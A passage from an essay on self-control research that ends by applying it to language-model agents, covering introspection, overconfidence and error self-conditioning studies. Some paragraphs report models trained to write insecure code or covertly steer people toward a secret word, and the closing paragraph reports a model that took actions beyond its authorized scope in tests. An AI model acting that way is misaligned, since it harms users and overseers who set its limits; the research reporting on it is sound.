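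The demanding tasks, however, raised reported fatigue by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Defenders of ego depletion therefore say that such experiments never created the depleted state, and Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argue that the project is not evidence either way. That conclusion goes too far, because the original theory was supposed to explain what happens after a few minutes of resisting cookies, and the project is good evidence that a few minutes of self-control usually has little effect on what people do next.

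*Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) used a much longer first task. People spent 30 to 40 minutes looking away from signals on a screen, then did a go/no-go task. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect size was between 0.31 and 0.35, and it hardly varied between samples.

In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, Baumeister thinks this result should settle the matter. He argues that luck can't explain the hundreds of earlier successes, because it would have produced just as many studies in which people did better when depleted. But reporting bias could explain the imbalance, since researchers who expect people to get worse may not publish the opposite result. Baumeister also complains that an editor made one team bury a positive result in an online supplement. If he means Vohs and colleagues, the complaint is unfair, since their abstract reports the 0.08 figure.

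In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, Inzlicht accepts the new result but thinks it shows only fatigue. Psychologists have known for a century that long mental work makes people perform worse. In his view, the result doesn't support the older studies, which used tasks of a few minutes to draw conclusions about prejudice, impulse buying and much else. He estimates that a new study would need about 320 people to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

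Baumeister and Inzlicht now agree about more than the titles of their papers suggest. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), which presents the current version of the theory, says that people conserve energy rather than run out of it, and recommends using longer and more tiring tasks in experiments. Both men also cite evidence from hospitals, where doctors prescribe more unnecessary antibiotics late in the day and staff wash their hands less often as a shift goes on. As with the finding about afternoon prostate operations, mental fatigue is only one possible explanation. *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity* (Ordali, Marcos-Prieto and colleagues, 2024) reports a possible mechanism. After long, demanding tasks, people showed sleep-like activity in the prefrontal cortex and behaved more aggressively in economic games.

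For someone trying to keep to a plan, the length of the effort seems to matter most. A dieter who turns down cake at lunch has little reason to fear that she has used up the willpower she needs for dinner, but she has more reason to expect trouble after a long afternoon of concentrated work.

### Why restraint feels like work

Even if people do worse after long effort, they may not have run out of anything. Baumeister himself reports that depleted people perform well again when offered a good incentive, though they are more tired afterwards. His former student Mark Muraven found in 2006 that people who merely expected a demanding task showed the same drop in self-control as those who had already done one, even though a task they had not yet done could not have depleted them.

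In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance* (2013), Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues suggest that the feeling of effort comes from comparing costs and benefits. A person can concentrate on only a few things at once, so concentrating on one task means giving up other uses of that attention. The value of the best alternative is the task's *opportunity cost*. On this account, people experience that cost as effort, and the unpleasant feeling pushes them to consider switching tasks.

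Suppose an hour of marking essays is worth 10 to a professor, and the best other use of his attention is worth 6. Marking is better by 4, and he finds it fairly easy. If he puts his phone on the desk and an hour of messages is worth 9 to him, marking is better by only 1. Marking now takes more effort, although the essays are no harder. If the later essays repeat the earlier ones and the value of marking drops to 8, he would gain by switching to the messages.

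This account explains why money restores performance, since money raises the value of continuing. It can also explain why effort tends to grow, if the task becomes less useful or the alternatives more attractive. But Ainslie points out that people can waste a whole afternoon without feeling any effort, although the opportunity cost is high. He suggests that thinking freely is rewarding in itself, and that constantly guarding against impulses is unpleasant because it takes this reward away. Adding variety makes repetitive laboratory tasks less tiring, which fits his suggestion but also fits the opportunity-cost account, because variety makes the task itself more rewarding.

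On either view, a tired person may have good reason to stop, but the feeling of effort isn't always reliable. The professor who prefers television on a Friday evening will feel that writing takes great effort, because he is comparing tonight's entertainment with thanks that won't come until Sunday. He should treat that feeling as a reason to check whether the work is still worth doing, and he will judge this more fairly if he also asks what he will think of the choice on Sunday.

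### Resisting temptations or meeting fewer of them

Resisting the phone takes some of the professor's attention even when he succeeds. If he spends 15 minutes of each hour noticing it, wondering who has written and turning back to the essays, he loses an hour in a four-hour evening. Leaving the phone in another room would take less than a minute.

Two studies of people's daily lives suggest that this difference is important. For *Everyday Temptations* (2012), Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues signalled 205 adults several times a day for a week and collected 7,827 reports of desires. Resistance usually worked. People acted on about 70 per cent of the desires they didn't try to resist and about 17 per cent of those they did try to resist. People with high self-control scores again reported fewer troublesome desires and resisted less often.

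In *What's So Great About Self-Control?* (2017), Milyavskaya and Inzlicht measured whether people achieved their goals, which Hofmann and colleagues had not done. They followed 159 students, who named their goals for the semester, recorded their temptations and efforts at control during one week, and later reported their progress. Students who had met more temptations felt more depleted and made less progress. The effort they had put into resisting made no clear difference.

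The figures from the first study show how resisting could prevent many lapses and still look useless in such data. Suppose one student meets 10 temptations a week and another meets 30, and both try to resist every one. With a failure rate of 17 per cent, the first lapses 1.7 times and the second 5.1 times. The second student resists three times as often and also lapses three times as often, although she would have lapsed 21 times if she hadn't tried to resist. Adjusting for the number of temptations removes some of this problem, but people also resist harder when a temptation is stronger.

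Other factors could also explain the link between temptation and poor progress. A student who is doing badly in chemistry may find other activities more tempting because chemistry has become discouraging. Another may work hard and rarely feel tempted to do anything else because they love chemistry. Telling either student to avoid temptation might change very little.

Experiments can separate these possibilities. In *A Stitch in Time*, Duckworth, White and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned students to different ways of pursuing a study goal for a week. Those who learned to change their surroundings, for example by removing distractions, reported more progress than those who learned to resist temptations when they arose. The students judged their own progress, and the study lasted only a week, but it is better evidence for avoiding temptation than either of the correlational studies.

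Avoiding temptation depends on having a fairly modest view of one's self-control. In *The Restraint Bias*, Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt (2009) led some smokers to believe that they were unusually good at controlling their impulses. These smokers exposed themselves to more temptation than others and were more likely to smoke. Confidence can help someone who is already facing a temptation, as it helped the man who ran more often because he expected to run, but it is dangerous when it leads people to seek temptation out.

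Avoiding temptation can also mean missing something good. The dieter can sit at the far end of the room, but if she stops going to dinners altogether, she loses her friends' company. Suppose each dinner is worth 5 to her apart from the food, and overeating takes away 8. If she overeats at half of them, she gains 1 on average by going. If she would overeat at three quarters, she loses 1. In both cases she would do better by going and asking a friend to sit between her and the dessert table.

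### Waiting when waiting is wrong

McGuire and Kable (2013), in *Rational Temporal Predictions Can Underlie Apparent Failures to Delay Gratification*, point out that whether giving up on a larger, delayed reward is a failure of self-control depends on when the reward is likely to come. Suppose a reward worth 10 will arrive after either 1 minute or 20, with equal probability, and each minute of waiting reduces the net payoff by 1.

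Waiting one minute and then leaving gives an even chance of getting the reward, so that plan is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. Waiting until the reward comes guarantees it but takes 10.5 minutes on average, so that plan is worth 10 − 10.5 = −0.5. If the reward hasn't come after the first minute, it must be 19 minutes away, and staying for it would be worth 10 − 19 = −9. A person who leaves at that point has followed the best plan throughout, though to an observer she would seem to have run out of patience.

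The average delay alone doesn't determine whether to keep waiting. Suppose the reward is equally likely to arrive at the end of any minute from the first to the twentieth. The average delay is still 10.5 minutes, and it isn't worth starting to wait. But someone who has already waited ten minutes has only 5.5 more to go on average, so staying is worth 4.5 to her. Here the expected remaining wait gets shorter as time passes, while in the first example it got longer. A passenger can reasonably become more confident that a regular bus will come soon as its scheduled time approaches, and less confident once it is so late that it has probably broken down.

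In an earlier experiment, McGuire and Kable let people learn such patterns by waiting repeatedly for money. People whose waits were usually either short or very long learned to give up sooner than people whose waits were equally likely to be any length within a range. So people can adjust their persistence to their circumstances, at least with practice and quick feedback.

Quitting on time may itself take self-control, because a person who has waited one minute may be tempted to wait another. So before she starts, she has to predict whether she will stop, much as Professor Procrastinate had to predict whether he would carry on. If p is the chance that she will leave when she should, starting to wait is worth 4 − 4.5(1 − p). This is positive when p is above about 0.11, so even a small chance of leaving on time can make it worth starting. But someone who knows that she never walks away should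 not start.

In Mischel's marshmallow experiments, the experimenter did not tell the children how long he would be away, so a four-year-old who expected him back soon could reasonably lose hope as the minutes passed. The child also had to trust him to come back with the second treat. In *Rational Snacking*, Kidd, Palmeri and Aslin (2013) gave 28 children a reason to trust or distrust the adult before the test. The adult promised to fetch better art materials and stickers, then brought them to half of the children and returned to the other half with only an apology. The first group then waited about 12 minutes on average for a second marshmallow, and the second group about 3. Nine of the 14 children in the first group lasted the full 15 minutes, compared with one of 14 in the second.

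The children in the second group had also missed out on the stickers, so perhaps they were upset or thought they deserved a treat. *Delaying gratification depends on social trust* makes a related criticism and describes experiments that used short descriptions and pictures of faces to change only how trustworthy somebody seemed. People were less willing to wait for a reward from someone they trusted less, even though that person had never let them down.

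*Varieties of trust in preschoolers' learning and practical decisions* describes a further test with children, who could wait up to 900 seconds. They waited 734 seconds on average in the ordinary condition. If an adult had broken her commitments, they waited an average of 535 seconds when the outcome was negative and 394 when it was positive. A broken promise seems to reduce waiting even when the outcome is good. A child who eats the marshmallow after such an experience may have as much self-control as one who waits.

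This makes it harder to interpret how the children did later in life. In the 1990 follow-up by Shoda, Mischel and Peake, children who had waited longer in some versions of the test tended to get better exam scores as teenagers. But the children came from a nursery school at Stanford University, and the researchers had exam scores for only a small number of those who had taken the most informative version.

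Watts, Duncan and Quan (2018), in *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*, analysed a larger and more varied group of 918 children, whose test ended after seven minutes. Waiting was still associated with achievement at age 15, but the correlation was about half as large as in the original research. It shrank by another two thirds when they allowed for family background, home environment and early cognitive ability. Most of the association came from whether a child could wait at least 20 seconds.

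These adjustments may remove too much. If self-control helps a three-year-old learn, comparing only children with the same early ability hides part of its benefit. Still, Sperber, Vandell and colleagues (2024) followed 702 of these children to age 26 and found that waiting didn't reliably predict how they were doing as adults. One short wait for a sweet is a poor measure of a child's self-control, and it doesn't justify teaching her that waiting is always better.

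### Rules that become too firm

A person with good reason to wait, work or abstain may protect her plan with a rule. Ainslie's theory explains how she can keep from giving in by treating today's choice as a precedent for a whole series, but he also thinks this has serious drawbacks. The more the rule depends on her record of keeping it, the more a single lapse can damage it.

Suppose a woman is trying not to smoke but has no strict rule, and she smokes on one day in 50. With a strict rule, her chance of breaking it on any day is one in 200. But when she breaks it, she decides that she has failed and smokes for 60 days before trying again. She then smokes on about 23 per cent of all days, compared with 2 per cent without the rule. The strict rule reduces her smoking only if she returns to it within about four days of a lapse.

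A person's failures can also restrict what she attempts. Ainslie describes a student who means to speak up in class and loses her nerve. She may treat this as a minor failure or as a sign that she can't overcome her shyness anywhere. In the second case, she protects her confidence in other situations by deciding that she is someone who can't talk in class, and she stops trying. Successes restrict a person too, since each becomes a precedent that she is afraid to break. Ainslie compares the result to an old bureaucracy made rigid by its accumulated rules.

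He has also argued that rules draw people's attention to whatever they can check easily. A professor whose rule is to write two pages every evening can easily tell whether he has followed it. He may therefore write two bad pages when he should have spent the evening thinking, or miss a friend's farewell party to avoid a gap in his record.

The studies of relapse support part of this, because they show that people often lose confidence after a lapse. But they don't compare people who follow strict rules with similar people who follow loose ones, so they can't show how often strictness makes matters worse. Someone with a bad addiction may both need a strict rule and be likely to relapse whatever rule she follows.

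Some people seem to have too much restraint. In *Self-Control for the Righteous*, Kivetz and Simonson (2002) offered people a choice between luxuries, such as a spa treatment, and cash worth at least as much. A substantial number chose the luxury, although on the usual view the cash is better because the winner could spend it on the luxury. They often explained that they would have spent the cash on something sensible. People were more likely to choose the luxury when the prize was far in the future or they had little chance of winning it, perhaps because the extravagance was then easier to accept.

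These people used precommitment against their own thrift because they expected to be too prudent when the time came, unlike Ulysses, who had himself tied up because he expected to be too easily tempted. Some people who pick a spa treatment may instead like receiving a treat that they didn't have to choose and pay for. But the explanations people gave, and the effect of delay, make Kivetz and Simonson's account plausible for at least some of the people who chose the spa treatment.

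Kivetz and Keinan (2006) found in *Repenting Hyperopia* that people's regrets about choosing work over pleasure tend to grow with time, while their regrets about choosing pleasure fade. ("Hyperopia" means long-sightedness.) Students were more likely to regret having enjoyed themselves too little over a winter break if it was a year ago than if it had just ended. This is some evidence that people restrain themselves too much, but later regret isn't an unbiased measure. Somebody who studied through the holidays may remember the parties she missed and forget that the work got her through an exam.

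A rule can be worth keeping even though it is sometimes wrong, because the alternative is to trust a judgement that temptation has distorted. Suppose that on 100 evenings when the professor would like to skip writing, he has a good reason on 10. Skipping gains him 5 points on each of those 10 evenings and loses him 4 on each of the others. If he follows a rule against skipping, he gives up the 50 points he could have gained on the 10 evenings.

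If he judges each evening as it comes, he might recognize 9 of the 10 good reasons and gain 45 points. But if temptation also leads him to accept 40 per cent of the bad ones, he skips 36 evenings when he shouldn't and loses 144. He ends up 99 points worse off than if he had followed the rule. To do better than the rule, he would have to accept fewer than one bad excuse in eight. The surgeon who cuts nothing until she has the critical view of safety accepts some unnecessary work for a similar reason, although illusion rather than desire distorts her judgement.

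This defence works only while the judgement behind the rule is better than the judgement it replaces. A person who makes rules in a calm moment may overestimate how much she will achieve, or undervalue pleasures that don't tempt her at the time. People who are always too thrifty won't correct this by deciding in advance, unless they commit themselves to spending.

The professor can avoid some of the errors of a strict rule by choosing its exceptions before he needs them. He might write on every free evening except birthdays and evenings when a friend is visiting from abroad. These exceptions are easy to recognize and hard to invent, so he can't use them as an excuse to watch television on an ordinary Friday. He can also set aside one day a year to decide whether the rule is still worth following.

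## Self-prediction and restraint in language-model agents

In Ainslie's theory, a person who breaks a rule has more reason to expect to break it again. Past lapses can affect a language-model agent even more directly, because it works from a written record of its own conduct. Such an agent is a program built around a large language model, which developers first train to predict the next piece of a text. During a task, the model reads a text containing the instructions, every action the agent has taken and every result. It then produces the next action, which other software carries out.

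A language model can predict its next action the same way it predicts the next result, because both are text. Meulemans and colleagues therefore see their embedded Bayesian agents as an idealized version of language-model agents. If a model did nothing but continue text, predicting a mistake and making it would be the same operation. A record full of mistakes would lead it to predict another, and so to make one.

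Developers then usually train the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards success rather than likely continuations. Experiments are needed to find out how much a finished agent still behaves like a predictor of its own record.

### Predicting oneself better than an observer can

A language model might predict its own behaviour using only what it has learned about how people and programs behave. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour does.

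In a typical question, the researchers gave the model some opening words, such as "Near the summits of Mount", and asked what the second letter of its continuation would be. If it would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer was "u". They trained one model on 30,000 examples about its own behaviour, and another on the same number of examples about the first model. They then tested both on new sets of prompts, without letting either write out its reasoning.

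Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the difference wasn't due to one of them being more capable. More examples didn't help GPT-4o much, as its accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

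Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 of another model's answers. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Afterwards, its predictions of its own behaviour matched its new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 per cent of the time. The Sarsa agent on the cliff, by contrast, could adjust to a change in its own behaviour only by experiencing the consequences.

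Binder and colleagues suggest that the model internally works out what it would write and then reads off the second letter. This would explain why the models did badly with longer answers. They couldn't predict the length of their own responses, or whether a film review they wrote would be favourable, any better than if they had always guessed the most common result. Llama also had no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting whether Llama would change an answer when asked "Are you sure?" Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent. Professor Procrastinate's question about his evenings in the spring is much more like these tasks than like naming a letter.

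A model might also predict itself better than other models do simply because they are less similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models from the Llama, Qwen, OLMo and Mistral families. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, that differed in a single detail. They measured how probable each model found each sentence, and separately asked it about their grammar. If a model has special access to itself, its answers should fit its own probabilities better than they fit those of a nearly identical model, such as one that differs only in its random starting point. They found no such advantage.

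The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Song and colleagues didn't train their models to report on themselves, and before such training, Binder's models did little better than guessing the most common response. But Binder and colleagues didn't use observers nearly identical to the model being predicted, so similarity could still explain some of the advantage they found.

Later tests have also given mixed results. One concerns *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes asking a model to write a sentence and judge its own temperature, then comparing its accuracy with that of another model that sees only the prompt and the sentence. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models'. By contrast,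 *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own answers were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed, which seems fair.

### Describing a learned tendency

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to behave in particular ways, such as preferring gambles or writing insecure code, without training them to describe this behaviour. When asked, the models could often describe it correctly.

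*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated these experiments with very small changes to the models. Gemma 2 9B, trained to take risks, described itself accurately every time. Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, trained to write insecure code, did so 85 per cent of the time. In a third experiment, Gemma 2 27B learned to steer people into saying a secret word. It showed awareness of its target in 66 per cent of answers for one word and 56 per cent for another.

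Bozoukov and colleagues got nearly the same self-descriptions by adding one fixed set of numbers to the model's internal activity. This suggests that a model can describe itself correctly without having examined its choices, because the same change may make it both choose gambles and call itself a gambler. Each set of numbers was also specific to one subject. The set for risk produced accurate self-descriptions about code at most 22 per cent of the time, so the models hadn't acquired a general ability to observe themselves.

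*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which researchers trained models to make choices using randomly selected weights for different attributes. For example, a model choosing flats might give light a large weight and price almost none. The models' later reports correlated with their actual weights at 0.54 and 0.50. Models without the training couldn't guess the weights, so common sense doesn't explain the result. But training may have stored a fact about the model's preferences, which the model then recalled without monitoring its choices. Similarly, a professor who knows only from his colleagues that he procrastinates can still use that knowledge to decline an invitation.

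None of these tests shows that models use what they can report about themselves. A model may correctly describe its code as insecure and then write more insecure code without adding a check.

### Deciding whether to take a task

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, studied a problem closer to the professor's. They offered models a series of nine programming contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its code worked and lost $1 if it didn't. Declining cost nothing, so a model should accept when its chance of success is above 0.5. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them. Before each decision, they asked the model to estimate its chance of success, and they left the results of earlier contracts in its context.

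All the models were overconfident, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates after repeated failures and roughly broke even. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half of the contracts. Its profits rose even though it got no better at predicting which tasks it could do.

For example, suppose a model can do 50 of 100 tasks. If it accepts all of them, it makes nothing. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about, and can do 30 of those, it makes $10. The model can make a profit with judgement only slightly better than chance, as long as it declines enough tasks.

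Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, with some aversion to risk. The models were therefore more like a professor who misjudges himself than one who knows his weakness and gives in to it. This is the clearest evidence here of self-prediction that guides action, but the researchers asked for the predictions, so it doesn't show that an agent would make or use them unprompted. The researchers also turned off the models' written reasoning for this experiment, because otherwise a model could have solved the task before estimating its chances.

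Longer tasks allow an agent to revise its estimate of its chance of success as it works. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 tasks that required changes to existing software. At several points, a second copy of the same model estimated the chance of success, using the work so far during the task and reviewing the finished code afterwards.

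| Model | Tasks completed correctly | Estimate a quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three quarters | After the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

The estimates fell during the work, but mostly by about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. An agent that stopped whenever its estimate dropped would have abandoned many tasks it was going to complete. Barkan and colleagues had found that Claude Sonnet models instead became more confident as they worked. The difference may be because Barkan and colleagues asked the working agent itself, whereas Kaddour and colleagues asked a copy and told it to look for signs of confusion.

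Asking the reviewer to find bugs, rather than to judge whether the code was correct, made it less overconfident. The share of failed tasks that it confidently approved fell from 72 to 45 per cent. This resembles the finding that surgeons read X-rays much better when they already suspected an injury. With GPT-5.2-Codex, however, this instruction lowered the confidence estimates equally for good and bad code. The researchers could correct that model's overconfidence more accurately by adjusting its estimates to fit its past results. An agent can learn from such a track record how often it fails, but not which tasks it should decline.

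Developers have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Astra, so these success rates and estimates may be out of date.

### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent can choose a suitable task and still fail to carry out its plan. Like the woman outside the pastry shop, who had to stop 100 separate impulses, an agent that gets each of 100 steps right with probability 0.99 has only about a 37 per cent chance of making no errors, if the errors are independent. More generally, with a probability of p per step, the number of steps it can complete with a 50 per cent chance of making no errors is

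H = ln(0.5)/ln(p)

This gives 69 steps when p is 0.99 and 693 when p is 0.999, so a small improvement in accuracy makes much longer tasks possible.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether errors are independent. They gave models a list of words with a number for each. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond the list. Without written reasoning, Qwen3 32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but its chance of having made no errors fell below 50 per cent within 15 turns.

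The models' accuracy on each new turn could have been falling because the record was getting longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers and varied how many of the replacements were wrong. Accuracy on turn 100 fell as they put more errors into the record, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Some models also did worse with a long record that contained no errors. Length alone had little effect on very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but they still made more mistakes when the record contained mistakes.

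Suppose an agent makes errors on 1 per cent of steps until its first error and on 5 per cent after that. Its chance of completing 100 steps without error is 37 per cent, the same as if its error rate stayed at 1 per cent, because self-conditioning begins only after the first error. But it will make about 2.5 errors on average instead of one. If it can repair one error but not two, self-conditioning lowers its chance of success from 74 to 46 per cent. Self-conditioning therefore reduces success most in tasks where an agent could otherwise have recovered from its errors.

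This is similar to the case of the man who ran less often because he expected to run less often. His expectation discouraged him, whereas a model may just be continuing the pattern in its record. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in their instructions. If so, the ability that helps a model learn from good examples also harms its performance when the examples are its own mistakes.

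Qwen3 models trained to reason before each answer were no less accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Their training had rewarded correct answers rather than likely continuations, and their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Either could explain why the earlier errors didn't affect them. Prompting other models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from lowering accuracy, but deleting older turns from the record reduced the effect. Deleting turns works in this task because the agent needs only the latest total, but an agent repairing software may need to remember what it has already tried.

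Reasoning also let models do more in a single turn. Without it, even the largest models tested could reliably add no more than about six numbers. With it, four models added far more with at least 80 per cent accuracy: GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would need an accuracy of about 99.99 per cent per step to do this, and Gemini about 99.8 per cent.

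Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' notes on failed runs of more realistic tasks. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20 per cent of failures on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, 33 per cent in a simulated web shop and 48 per cent in a simulated household. These figures are rough because the researchers had to judge from the notes whether an agent was repeating its mistakes, and an agent may do so only because it can't find an alternative.

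### Acting too soon and deliberating too long

Agents also have to hold back from an action that looks good so far. Suppose an agent can play either of two slot machines. The first pays $1 half of the time, and the second pays $1 four times in five. The agent tries each once, and only the first pays, which happens one time in ten. An agent that always picks the machine with the better average so far will then play the first one forever, earning an average of 30 cents less per play than it would on the second.

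*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) reports this sort of greedy choice in language models playing similar games and noughts and crosses. It also reports *frequency bias*, a tendency to favour actions that appear often in the record, and a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model fails to act on knowledge it has. This gap differs from the problem in the contract experiment, where the models acted sensibly on bad estimates.

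The knowing-doing gap may be closer to the surgeon's slip than to weakness of will. The model may simply produce a familiar response, and nothing in these results requires a craving that competes with its better judgement. Schmied and colleagues narrowed the gap by having models write out their reasoning and using reinforcement learning to reward what worked. This training also made the models explore more. It probably changed which response came first, much as joystick practice changed patients' responses to alcohol, rather than teaching the models to suppress a bad one.

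Cuadron and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite fault, in which an agent deliberates at length instead of acting. Sinha and colleagues found a related problem when they told models to check their previous total before each new addition. Gemma 3 models became more accurate at first, but their performance collapsed sooner because the checks used up the space available for the record. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited, because they often made mistakes when checking. Extra monitoring made some performances worse, as it does when people choke under pressure, but the causes here were limited space and unreliable checks rather than interference with an automatic skill.

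Checking also costs money. In the study by Kaddour and colleagues, searching for bugs cost 52 cents per task, compared with 23 cents for an ordinary review. The extra 29 cents is worth paying if it prevents an expensive failure, but not if a correction based on the agent's track record would work as well.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model had also become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and that OpenAI faced a choice between making it more persistent and preventing unauthorized actions. Persistence is often a sign of good self-control, since a persistent agent keeps to its plan despite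 obstacles and distractions. But greater persistence can make an agent more likely to exceed the limits its users have set, unless its plan includes those limits.
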